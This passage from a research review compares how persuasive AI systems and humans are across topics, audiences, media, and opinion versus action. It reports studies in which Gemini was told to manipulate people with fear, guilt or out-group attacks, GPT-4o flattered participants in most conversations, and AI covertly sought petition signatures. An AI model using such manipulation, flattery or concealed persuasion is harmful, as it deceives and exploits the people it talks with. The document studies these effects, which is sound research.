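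The odds ratios in the table compare Gemini with the cards. A ratio of 1 means the outcome was equally likely with either. To count as having strengthened their view, people had to start neutral or on the side being argued for, and then move at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. People who started on the opposite side could count as having changed sides.

| Outcome | Gemini's instructions | Policy | Finance | Health |
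|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their view | Manipulate | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 |
| | Goal only | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Changed sides | Manipulate | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| | Goal only | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or sought advice | Manipulate | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Goal only | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Committed money | Manipulate | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| | Goal only | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.02 |

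Gemini's advantage over the cards was smallest in health on all four outcomes. It was largest in finance on three outcomes and in policy on the fourth. In the health studies, people who talked to the version of Gemini given only a goal were less likely than people who read the cards to strengthen their views (95% interval for the odds ratio 0.58 to 0.93).

The cards make these ratios hard to compare across domains, because they were persuasive too. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because they presented the information as reviews from ordinary users, while the finance cards quoted analysts. The percentages behind the odds ratios show how much this matters:

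| Outcome | Condition | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened their view | Cards | 47% | 17% | 58% |
| | Gemini, told to manipulate | 56% | 49% | 59% |
| Changed sides | Cards | 31% | 35% | 46% |
| | Gemini, told to manipulate | 49% | 65% | 55% |

People who talked to the manipulative version strengthened their views more often in health than in finance. Finance has the far higher odds ratio because so few people there strengthened their views after reading the cards. Finance also ranked first for changing sides, but health ranked above policy. The study had no neutral control group, so it doesn't establish which domain Gemini was most persuasive in.

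Whatever effect the cards had, Gemini seems to have been a worse conversation partner in the health studies. Participants rated the manipulative version's knowledge at 3.3 out of 5 in those studies, compared with 4.2 in finance and 4.4 in policy, and they found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training made Gemini more cautious about health and more likely to stick to the information in its instructions. If so, a model with different safety training might not have the same weakness.

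More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. In the policy studies, 30.3% of Gemini's messages contained a manipulative technique when it was instructed to use one and 8.8% when it wasn't, but the two versions' results did not differ significantly. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to succeed, while those in which Gemini attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources were more likely to. Gemini may have used fear and guilt when people were already resisting, so these correlations don't show that the appeals backfired. Akbulut and colleagues counted the techniques only in the policy conversations, so fear could still work better when the subject is health.

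Results also differed by country, mostly between India and the other two. But those comparisons pool the people who talked to Gemini with those who read the cards, so they show how readily people in each country changed their answers or committed money in response to either.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that none of the three domains is highly predictive of the others. Their results support this for the size of effects, since someone who had seen only the finance studies would have greatly overestimated Gemini's effects in health. But the study tested only Gemini, so it can't show whether a model that did worse than Gemini in finance would do better than it in health.

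The two sets of instructions provide a small substitute if we treat them as two persuaders who each argued in all three domains. The manipulative version did at least as well on all four outcomes in every domain, so their ranking never reversed. But the share of people who changed sides was about 14 percentage points higher with the manipulative version in health, and under 4 points higher in policy and finance. Many of the differences are small enough to be chance, and two versions of the same model have the same knowledge. Persuaders with different strengths, such as a model that knows a great deal about investing and one that talks freely about medicine, would be more likely to rank differently from one topic to another.

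## Do different audiences respond to different persuaders and messages?

Even on a single issue, a persuader may win over one audience and lose another. In presidential elections, though, there is good evidence that audiences differ less than campaigns assume when they pay for targeted advertising. Socrates made a similar assumption in the *Phaedrus*, that different kinds of people need different speeches.

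Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 ads during the 2016 US campaign. In each of 29 weeks, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,000 or 2,000 Americans, and the researchers randomly assigned them to watch current political ads or an ad for car insurance. In total, they ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an ad moved ratings of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale in the direction its makers wanted. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

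Attack ads did about as well as ads that praised a candidate, and ads from outside groups did about as well as those from the candidates themselves. People in battleground states, who see far more political advertising, responded much like people elsewhere. An ad shown again in a later week worked about as well as it had the first time.

Coppock and colleagues also point out that their data could easily have given the opposite impression. If they had published only the statistically significant weekly results, readers would have seen one ad backfire badly in May, then another succeed and two more backfire in October. Theorists would then have looked for what made those ads and weeks special, although chance explains the pattern about as well.

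### Persuasion in parallel

Coppock calls the general pattern "persuasion in parallel". Groups that disagree with each other still move in the same direction, and by similar amounts, when they receive the same message. If 70% of one party and 30% of the other support a policy, a good ad might raise support to 73% and 33%. The parties would remain 40 points apart, but there would be no backlash in either. If this held for every message, the best ad for Democrats would also be the best ad for Republicans, so a campaign could use the same ad for both.

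The 2016 results by party fit this claim only partly. The table shows average effects on candidates' ratings, where a positive number means that the ads helped the side they were meant to help:

| Viewers | Ads for the Democratic side | Ads for the Republican side |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Independents | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Republicans | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Democrats responded to their own side's ads but not to the other side's, while Republicans responded about equally to both. Judging by the standard errors, this difference between the parties could be due to chance.

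Small effects can also vary a lot in proportion to their size. Coppock and colleagues estimate that the true effects on ratings within groups, defined by party and type of state, have a standard deviation of 0.15. That is almost three times the average effect, so if the effects were normally distributed, more than a third would be negative. When the groups are combined, the standard deviation between experiments is only 0.07. Taken at face value, these figures mean that only about a fifth of the variance comes from some ads being better with everyone, and most of the rest from differences in how groups responded. But for voting intentions both standard deviations are 2 points, which would imply no such differences. The estimates are too rough to settle whether the groups responded differently, but they make it unlikely that the ads had a large effect on any of these groups.

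### Matching messages to motives

Party and state may be the wrong characteristics to look at. Psychologists have often tried to match messages to people's motives instead. For example, a message recruiting volunteers might stress networking if the reader wants to make contacts, or the benefits to society if the reader wants to help others.

*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experiments of this kind, with 206,482 participants. Matched messages had an advantage equivalent to a correlation of 0.20, or about 0.4 standard deviations. The correlation was 0.30 when they were compared with messages that conflicted with people's motives, but only 0.17 when they were compared with generic ones. The second figure is more relevant to a campaign that now sends everyone the same message.

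Even 0.17 is surprisingly large. It corresponds to about a third of a standard deviation, or 10 percentage points if opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30. An entire conversation with an AI system moved opinions by about that much in the UK experiments. The figure may not carry over to real campaigns, because about 64% of the studies used students, and the advantage was smaller for longer messages and fell below 0.10 among medical patients. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found little sign of publication bias overall, but many of the interaction effects were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the published results may be somewhat inflated.

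The advantage also varied widely. The researchers estimate that about half of effects are 0.20 or more and about a tenth are −0.20 or less. If the effects are normally distributed, roughly one matched message in four would do worse than the message it was compared with. So someone who knows a person's motives still has to write a message that appeals to those motives effectively.

Some of the apparent benefit of matching a message to its audience may come from avoiding a mismatch. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, ran two experiments with American adults to separate the benefit of matching from the harm of mismatching. Political mismatches, such as showing liberals an appeal to conservative values, did more harm than political matches did good. The researchers conclude that a generic message may sometimes be the better choice. That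 would make sense for a campaign that often misjudges who is reading.

### How much targeting gains over the best single message

A generic message is easy to outperform if nobody chose it for being good. To decide whether targeting is worth the money, a campaign needs to know how much more it would gain from targeting than from sending everyone its best message.

Ben Tappin and four colleagues directly tested whether different ads persuade different people in 2022, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. They first showed more than 23,000 people various video ads for either an immigration bill or a universal basic income. They used the results to train a statistical model to predict which ad would work best on whom. They then assigned more than 5,000 new people to a control group or to see one of three ads: a random one, the best one from the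 first phase, or the one the model predicted would work best on them.

Choosing which ad to show people based on one characteristic, such as their party, could make the ads 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best ad. For example, if the best ad moved support by 3 points, the targeted ads would move it by about 5. Using more characteristics, up to four in total, did not increase the gain. The gain differed substantially between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment on a less common type of campaign.

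A gain of 70% requires people to respond very differently to the same ads. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a set of ads has effects that average zero and are unrelated between the groups. Averaging each ad's effects over both groups partly cancels its strengths and weaknesses, so the averages vary less than the effects within each group, by a factor of √2. If the effects are normally distributed, choosing the best ad for each group is therefore √2 times as effective as choosing the best ad overall, a gain of 41%. The gain is smaller if the average ad helps a little, or if some ads work better with everyone. To reach 70%, a campaign would need more groups, or ads that please one group and put off the other.

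If the 70% isn't mostly chance, the ads for that policy probably ranked differently in different groups, which Coppock's parallel pattern would rule out. The extra characteristics may have been useless because party and ideology already captured most of the disagreement. But they also split the data into smaller groups, which makes it harder to estimate which ad is best for each.

Other research suggests that campaigns should focus first on finding a good message. In a series of large experiments, Hewitt (2022, *What's at stake in political messaging?*) found that one message could be many times more effective than another with the same aim. Differences between subgroups were much less reliable. Moral reframing, which appeals to a group's own values, had mixed results across issues.

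AI makes it easy to write a separate message for each person, but this has not clearly made messages more persuasive. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, GPT-4 wrote messages tailored to each person's politics and demographics. These messages were persuasive, but no more so than its best untargeted message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports effects of 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and no clear benefit from customising the messages. In the UK experiments, using personal details increased the effect of AI conversations by less than half a point. A model told to write for a retired teacher may rely on a stereotype of retired teachers, whereas Tappin's team used data on how similar people had responded to each ad.

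Ads matched to people's personalities have done slightly better than mismatched ads. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports consistent but "rather small" gains across four studies. In a simulation based on the results, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match persuaded 2,490 more people per 100,000, and replacing the worst possible match persuaded 11,405 more. The studies relied on people's ratings of how persuasive an ad was, which may overstate how much it would change their views.

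Results from a real campaign are harder to interpret. Haenschen (2022) ran a Facebook advertising experiment on 871,479 Texans before the 2018 midterm elections and found no overall effect on turnout. One of the four types of ad, which covered abortion rights and women's healthcare, raised predicted turnout by 1.66 percentage points in competitive districts, mainly among women. Women in those districts may well have been the right audience for it, but chance could also explain the result. The experiment tested four types of ad in two types of district, which makes eight comparisons, so even if no ad had any effect, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one significant result.

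### The same speech from different speakers

In most comparisons of political ads, the speaker changes along with the words, so researchers have to keep the words the same to measure the speaker's effect.

Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, did this with recordings of Barack Obama and Donald Trump. They took one pro-immigrant and one anti-immigrant excerpt from each president's speeches and hired an actor to record the same four excerpts. About 13,000 Democrats and Republicans heard one of these eight recordings, a speech in which one of the presidents pardoned a Thanksgiving turkey, or nothing. The survey named the president when participants heard his own voice, but introduced the actor's recordings only as presidential speeches read by an actor.

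The presidents moved views on immigration by about 2% to 8%. In nearly all cases, most of this came from the words, since the actor saying them had much the same effect. A president's identity added to the effect in only two of the eight combinations of speaker, speech and party: Obama's anti-immigrant speech to Democrats and Trump's pro-immigrant speech to Republicans. In those two, identity accounted for 44% to 60% of the change. Being reminded of a president wasn't enough to change views on immigration, since hearing him talk about turkeys had no effect on them.

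Afrouzi and colleagues explain this as the product of two factors: how unexpected the message is from that speaker, and how reliable the listener thinks the speaker is. If either is close to zero, the speaker adds almost nothing. This happens when Republicans hear Trump oppose immigration, because they trust him but aren't surprised, and when Democrats hear him support it, because they are surprised but don't trust him.

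The presidents' advantage therefore depended on the combination of persuader, message and audience. Neither president was generally more persuasive than an actor reading his words, at least on this issue. Trump was better than the actor at persuading Republicans to think well of immigrants, and Obama was better at persuading Democrats to want stricter policies. With only one leader from each party, the experiment can't show whether another trusted Republican would have done as well as Trump. The actor's delivery also differed from the presidents', but if that were the main reason for their advantage, they should have had it with the other speeches and audiences too.

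### One unwelcome opinion

Most persuaders aren't famous, so their audience has to guess from what they say whose side they are on. In *Disagreement Spillovers*, Bonomi (2026) tested what happens when a persuader reveals an opinion on an unrelated issue. The experiments included about 6,500 Americans, and the main one was about whether the US should join the CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement. Participants first gave their views on abortion. They then read an argument for or against joining, either alone or with a pro-life or pro-choice statement from the same source. A control group read nothing.

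The table shows the change in the percentage of people who supported joining, compared with the control group. The figures for arguments on their own follow from Bonomi's other estimates.

| Argument | On its own | With an abortion stance the reader shared | With an abortion stance the reader opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| For joining | +2 | +4 | −11 |
| Against joining | −48 | −48 | −28 |

A shared stance on abortion made almost no difference, but an opposed stance reduced the argument's effect by 13 points in one direction and 20 in the other. From a source with an opposed stance, the argument for joining left support lower than if the source had said nothing.

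The penalty disappeared when Bonomi attributed the two statements to different sources, which suggests the penalty wasn't simply due to abortion putting people in a bad mood. It remained when he presented the source as non-partisan and when he looked only at independents, so readers were not just using abortion to guess the source's party. A second experiment, which combined a tax reform with support for banning adoptions by transgender people, produced a similar pattern.

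This is enough to reverse a ranking of persuaders. If two equally skilled people advocate the trade agreement, one openly pro-life and the other openly pro-choice, each will be more persuasive with readers who share their view of abortion. A third who never mentions abortion should do about as well with each audience as the advocate who shares its view. A persuader can therefore do well with everyone by giving nobody a reason for hostility. This is a fairly general skill, though it consists mostly of not mentioning divisive views.

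### When people think the AI is biased

An AI system that talks to strangers has some of the same advantage, because many people don't associate it with a party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*) tested what happens when people do. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control works well. ChatGPT tried to correct one of these beliefs in three rounds of messages. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed. The strongest version also suggested that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had ties to that party, and showed him with one of its politicians.

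Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, a 28% reduction in persuasion (95% interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who abandoned the belief completely fell from 34% to 22%. A message that mentioned bias without saying which side it favoured did not have the same effect.

The real reduction may be greater than 28%. The researchers selected participants who agreed with a mistaken belief, and people selected for an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time, even if nobody persuades them. If, for illustration, 0.3 of the 1.20 points came from this drift, the conversation would have contributed 0.9, and the warning would have removed 38% of that.

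In the conversations, people who had read the strongest version of the warning wrote more and argued back more, rather than losing interest or dismissing the arguments. This suggests that the warning worked by giving ChatGPT a more difficult audience, since its knowledge and instructions stayed the same. In a contest between AI systems, a similar warning about only one of them could change their ranking without any change in their abilities.

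Other warnings have been less effective. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings on ads tailored to people's personalities, and the tailored ads still had an advantage. People may object more to a persuader from the other side than to one who has studied them, but this is only a guess because the studies differ in many other ways.

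An audience's politics can affect persuasion even when nobody mentions the persuader's political loyalties. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that people were persuaded less when an AI model argued against their own party. They expected but did not find differences by interest in politics, news consumption or familiarity with AI, characteristics one might use to pick out a gullible audience.

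### People who have already made up their minds

Someone who has supported a party for thirty years is hard for anyone to persuade. If commitment halves every persuader's effect, the best persuader for undecided people will also be the best for committed ones. But if it also changes which persuaders people will listen to, the best persuader may differ between the two audiences.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested AI persuasion in conversations about the leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, and about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. According to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, the US presidential experiment had more than 2,300 participants, and the model was instructed to be respectful, stick to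 facts and adapt its arguments to each person's stated preferences.

The AI conversations shifted candidate preferences in all three countries, by more than video ads usually do. Their effect was larger on the ballot measure than in the US presidential race. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that support rose by nearly 15 points among people who were sceptical of the measure, and that the measure divided the parties less than the presidential race did. In the archive of campaign ads, effects were also smaller in the 2020 presidential race than in down-ballot races.

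Differences in commitment could explain the gap, but so could differences in what people already knew. Most Americans had heard a great deal about Harris and Trump, and probably much less about psychedelic drugs, so AI had more to tell them about the ballot measure. When Lin and colleagues stopped the AI models from using facts and evidence, the models' persuasive power fell by more than half, according to PsyPost. Having fewer new facts to offer about the candidates could therefore account for much of the difference. Comparisons between the three countries have a similar problem, because the candidates and parties differed along with how firmly people supported them. To separate commitment from knowledge, researchers would need to study voters who know a lot about an issue but have no firm view, and others who have a firm view but know little.

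Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that AI seemed better at persuading people who opposed its candidate than at strengthening the views of people who already supported that candidate. Opponents have further to move, and some may disagree without being strongly committed to their view. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so this knowledge alone doesn't make people immune to persuasion.

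None of these experiments compared several persuaders on both committed and uncommitted audiences, but a hypothetical example shows what to look for. Suppose a skilled persuader would move an open-minded audience by 10 points and an average one would move it by 6, and that commitment cuts both effects by 60%, to 4 and 2.4. The skilled persuader is still ahead. Now suppose both audiences see the skilled persuader as an opponent, and that this reduces the skilled persuader's effect by 3 points in each. The skilled persuader still does better with the open-minded audience, by 7 points to 6, but does worse with the committed one, by 1 to 2.4. If being seen as an opponent instead reduced the effect by 30%, the skilled persuader would do better with both audiences.

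So the answer depends partly on whether the penalty for being on the wrong side shrinks as persuasion gets harder. Bonomi's results suggest that it doesn't shrink in proportion. The argument for the trade agreement gained only 2 points on its own, but an unwelcome stance on abortion lowered its effect by 13 points. A penalty proportional to the gain could at most have erased it, not turned it into a loss. But the two trade arguments differed in strength, not in how committed their readers were. DiGiuseppe and Robison did compare readers by commitment to a party, and found that their warning's effect did not differ significantly between the strongest partisans and everyone else. With about 500 people in each condition, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

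Moral conviction, the sense that a question is a matter of right and wrong, may be the commitment most likely to change who persuades best. In Bonomi's experiments, disagreement about a moral issue made economic arguments less persuasive, while disagreement about economics weakened moral arguments much less. But he didn't measure how strongly each person saw abortion as a moral question, and abortion is also more familiar than a trade agreement, which might explain the difference. A direct test would measure moral conviction first, then randomly assign people to several persuaders whose loyalties they know.

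In the UK expert study, AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who initially disagreed with the stance, so disagreement alone didn't favour the humans. But those people had no particular reason to think their partner was from the other side.

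## Does changing opinions in text carry over to speech and to action?

Most of the AI systems and people compared so far typed their arguments, and researchers judged them by how far readers' answers moved on a scale. A campaign may want to know whether the same persuaders would do best over the phone, or at getting people to sign something.

If a medium helps every persuader equally, their ranking stays the same, just as it does with an easy issue. To test whether skill carries over from one medium to another, researchers need to compare at least two persuaders who each use at least two media.

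### One message in several media

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, compared video with text in a study of 7,609 Americans. They used 48 professionally made political ads and 24 popular YouTube videos about Covid-19. For each message, they randomly assigned participants to watch the video, read a transcript that also described the important images, or see nothing.

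Video moved attitudes roughly twice as much as transcripts did. The transcripts moved them by 0.07 standard deviations for the ads and 0.14 for the Covid clips, and video added another 0.08 and 0.11. These additions are small, about 2 or 3 points if opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 30. Wittenberg and colleagues think their experiments probably overstate video's advantage, because few people who want to persuade in writing would publish a transcript.

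Video had a larger advantage in convincing people that an event had really happened, at over a quarter of a standard deviation. People who watched Bernie Sanders call for free public college were surer that he had said it than people who read it, but being sure he said it is not a reason to agree with him.

Video's advantage over text in changing attitudes was much the same across clips and across viewers of different ages, parties and levels of political knowledge. The clips would therefore rank in much the same order of persuasiveness as videos and as transcripts. The advantage may vary more between clips than the results show, because the analysis pulls each clip's estimate toward the average.

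Older research found that the better medium depends on how hard the message is to follow. Chaiken (1975), in *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, a master's thesis supervised by Alice Eagly, had about 250 people judge a dispute over a cancelled Christmas bonus. They read, heard or watched a law student argue that the company owed its workers no compensation. One version used short sentences and everyday words. The other made the same points in longer sentences and rarer words, so that a pay rise became a "wage accretion". The table shows how far opinions on a 15-point scale moved toward the company, compared with a control group that had read only the background to the case:

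| Version | Written | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.94 | 3.75 | 4.78 |
| Difficult | 4.73 | 2.32 | 3.02 |

The easy version did best on video, and the difficult version did best in writing. This interaction is very unlikely to be due to chance, but each figure is based on only about 40 people. When Chaiken compared the media in pairs, the only significant difference was that writing did better than audio for the difficult version. *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* (Stiff and Mongeau, 2016) describes the same pattern in a 1976 article by Chaiken and Eagly.

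Comprehension probably explains part of the difference between readers and the other audiences. Readers had seven minutes for about 955 words, enough time to reread hard sentences, and they understood the difficult version nearly as well as the easy one. Listeners and viewers understood much less of the difficult version. But comprehension can't explain why readers found the difficult version more persuasive. Perhaps they took the difficult language as a sign that the lawyer knew the law.

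The two studies don't really conflict, because Chaiken also found that video did best when the message was easy, and advertisers and YouTubers try to make clips that anyone can follow. Chaiken's difficult message is more like a conversation in which an AI system packs in dozens of factual claims. If that conversation were spoken, the listener might miss many of them.

### Different speakers in several media

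The law student's speech also allows a small comparison of persuaders. Chaiken had an actor deliver it both confidently and hesitantly, changing his tone of voice, posture and gestures. The confident delivery moved opinions further than the hesitant one, by about a point in audio but only about 0.2 points on video. Neither difference was large enough to rule out chance, and one actor changing his delivery is a poor substitute for two people who differ in ability.

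In a later experiment, which Stiff and Mongeau also describe, Chaiken and Eagly (1983) compared likable and unlikable speakers. The likable speaker was more persuasive on video than in audio or writing, and the unlikable speaker was less persuasive on video. Video draws attention to the speaker, so the speaker's likability matters more. Other experiments that Stiff and Mongeau review found much the same for trustworthy and untrustworthy speakers. In *An investigation of the effects of language style and communication modality*, the medium also changed how much powerful or powerless language affected agreement with the speaker's recommendation.

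So a persuader's success depends partly on the medium, but the ranking of persuaders could still be the same in each medium. A likable speaker, for example, could lead narrowly in writing and widely on video. The ranking would reverse only if persuaders had different strengths. A disagreeable speaker with good arguments might beat a charming one with weak arguments in a text chat, where nobody sees either of them, but lose on television.

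The professional canvassers who competed with AI in the UK could only type and couldn't be seen or heard, so their results don't show how persuasive they would be compared with other people on a doorstep.

### Listening and speaking aloud

A live conversation also lets a persuader show that they are listening, which many canvassers consider essential. The experiment in *Listen for a change?* tested this with trained professional canvassers, who held video calls of about ten minutes each with 1,485 people in the US about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser practised high-quality, nonjudgmental listening.

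The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and both effects lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and consider the conversation more carefully, but it did not make the story more persuasive.

All of these conversations took place by video, so they can't show whether a canvasser who does well on video would do well in text. They do weaken one reason to expect canvassers to rank differently in text. In this experiment, patient listeners gained only a better impression, even though the persuadee could see and hear them, which ought to have helped.

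*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for speech. People in the UK talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants included a control group who recorded their own views without talking to anyone. GPT-4o flattered people or avoided really challenging them in at least 87% of conversations, whichever position it took. People rated conversations of this kind as more persuasive, but their opinions did not move further.

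The researchers had told GPT-4o to hold its position but not to persuade anyone, yet it still changed people's opinions. On a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far), it shifted people by 0.96 points when it argued for "not far enough" and by 0.38 points when it argued for "too far". With no assigned position, it shifted them by 0.37 points toward "not far enough". The 0.96-point shift corresponds to almost 10 percentage points, about as much as AI systems achieved in typed conversations about UK policy, although the topics and instructions were very different.

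GPT-4o also argued differently for the two positions. It brought up new evidence in 98% of conversations when arguing for "not far enough" and in 88% when arguing for "too far". It also hedged and changed the subject more often when arguing for "too far". Frantzi and colleagues suspect that the model's training favours "not far enough", but they point out that good arguments for "too far" may be scarcer.

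They conclude that the persuasive effects found in text persist in speech. The experiment supports this in the sense that AI can change opinions by voice, but nobody in it typed, so it can't show whether GPT-4o was more or less persuasive than it would have been in writing. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 in both text and speech in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, and it was more persuasive than a control conversation in each. But only 32 people typed and 24 spoke, too few to compare the two media usefully, and those who spoke could also read a transcript on screen.

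Speech might reduce AI's lead over the best humans. In the typed contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI sent nearly 300 words at a time and lost its lead over coached debaters when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. In the feminism experiment, the person and GPT-4o together spoke about 1,310 words, about as many as in four or five of those AI messages. A voice call would hold every persuader to roughly that pace. If speed was the main reason for AI's lead over the debaters, the debaters might match it on the phone, while AI should still beat ordinary people. To test this, researchers would need to have the same AI systems and the same humans argue in both text and speech.

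### From agreeing to signing

Many campaigns also aim to change what people do more than what they think. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Each experiment used eight real petitions from organisations such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, Liberty and Compassion in World Farming. Topics included the voting system, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs.

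Participants first rated their support for a petition and the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. They then exchanged typed messages for about seven minutes with an AI model that the researchers had told to get them to sign without revealing this aim. A control group instead talked with AI about a neutral subject, such as recycling. Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes counted as having signed only if they went to a separate web page, gave their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation and clicked a button.

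Conversations with a persuasive AI raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The first experiment also measured other actions. People in the persuasive conversations gave 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus to the organisation, worth about 8 pence. In another task, participants could click a button up to 100 times, raising 3 pence for the organisation with each click. Persuasion added 2.3 clicks, but that result depended on a single petition, about child poverty. When participants could move the money they had raised to another charity at no cost to themselves, those in the persuasive conversations were 11.3 points more likely to leave it with the organisation. The units differ, but the larger effects were on actions that took little money or effort. Someone who can persuade people to sign a petition may therefore be less successful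 at persuading them to volunteer for a weekend.

### Do the same methods change minds and prompt action?

Hackenburg and colleagues found little correlation between how much a condition raised support for a petition and how much it raised signing. In their first experiment, which tested five AI models with three kinds of instruction each, the correlation across the 15 conditions was 0.05. In the second, which gave AI models eight different persuasion strategies, it was 0.18 across strategies. If changing minds and prompting action took the same skill, the conditions that raised support most should also have raised signing most.

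Both figures are close to zero, but they come from very few data points. Fisher's transformation shows how uncertain they are. It converts a correlation *r* from *n* data points into a number whose error is roughly normal:

> z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. These intervals were calculated for this report from the study's published correlations, and they treat the conditions as independent.

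Small differences between the strategies make a correlation even harder to detect. All eight raised signing, by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. The effects varied more than they would by chance, but their true standard deviation was probably only about 2 points. In the first experiment, with around 430 people per condition, chance alone would scatter the results by about that much. If the true effects there also varied by about 2 points, half of the variation in signing between conditions was noise, which would make any correlation look about 30% weaker than it was. After a rough allowance for noise, the two experiments together are compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.7. They make it unlikely that methods rank in the same order on support as on signing, but they don't show that support and signing are unrelated.

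The results for information are better evidence of a difference between raising support and getting people to sign. Telling the AI to give facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to raise support, as in earlier AI experiments. But in the second experiment it came last for signing, at 16.2 points, compared with an average of about 20 for the other strategies. The best strategy, at 23.7 points, let the AI choose from all the others. The next best were if–then plans, in which people say when and how they will act, and leading people through a series of increasingly specific commitments. In the first experiment, information also raised support much more than other instructions did, but made little difference to signing either way.

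The participants' own accounts fit this. Across the conditions in the first experiment, how much people felt they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support, but at −0.15 with the effect on signing. The same calculation gives intervals of about 0.64 to 0.96 and −0.61 to 0.39, which don't overlap. Noise in the signing results probably doesn't explain so large a difference, unless the conditions barely differed in how well they prompted people to sign.

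One plausible explanation is that the two effects happened to different people. Support rose mainly among those who had not already supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who had. For example, someone sceptical of a petition to protect trees may learn about ancient woodland and think better of the idea, but not enough to sign and give an email address. Someone who already supports it has little to learn and may only need a prompt to sign. Political scientists call changing the sceptic's mind persuasion and getting the supporter to act mobilisation. Hackenburg and colleagues report a check suggesting that the pattern is not explained by supporters starting near the top of the seven-point scale, where they have little room to show more support.

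If this explanation is right, increasing support and getting people to sign may look like separate skills partly because they affect different audiences. Correlating the effects on support and signing separately among existing supporters and among everyone else would show how much of the difference remains when the audience is the same.

The instructions also complicate the comparison. The goal of every persuasive conversation was to get a signature, so changes in opinion were a by-product, and support rose by an average of only 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. A model trying to change opinions might have used the same strategies differently, and its success at changing them could be more closely related to its success at getting signatures.

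Research on ordinary persuasive messages has reached a very different conclusion. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) examined 317 studies comparing two versions of a message, covering 22 choices a writer might make. The relative success of the versions was "strikingly similar" whether the studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This is much more evidence than two experiments with AI. But two versions of a message often just make the same case in different ways, whereas an if–then plan is designed to get someone to act and gives them no new reason to agree. Attitude and behaviour results may agree when studies compare versions of a message but not when they test an if–then plan. The results can also agree on average across many studies but differ in individual campaigns.

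None of this shows that some persuaders are better at changing minds and others at prompting action. The petition experiments compared methods, and one AI system can use any of them, depending on what its user wants. The first experiment also compared five models, but the published correlation mixes differences between models with differences between instructions. Ranking the models separately on support and on signing would be a more direct test, though five is a small number. The best evidence about persuaders suggests a general ability, since AI beat professional canvassers at both changing opinions and raising donations. But the gap was large and the two kinds of persuader were very different, so we may learn little from it about how closely matched persuaders would compare.

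The choice of strategy still matters to a campaign that tests its AI system on opinions and then uses it to collect signatures. The campaign might well choose the instruction to give facts about the issue, which was the worst of the eight strategies for collecting signatures. It would then gain about 16 signatures per hundred conversations, still about two thirds of the nearly 24 it would gain with the best strategy. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because comparing the highest and lowest of eight noisy results exaggerates the difference.

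## Do bounded attitude scales create a ceiling?

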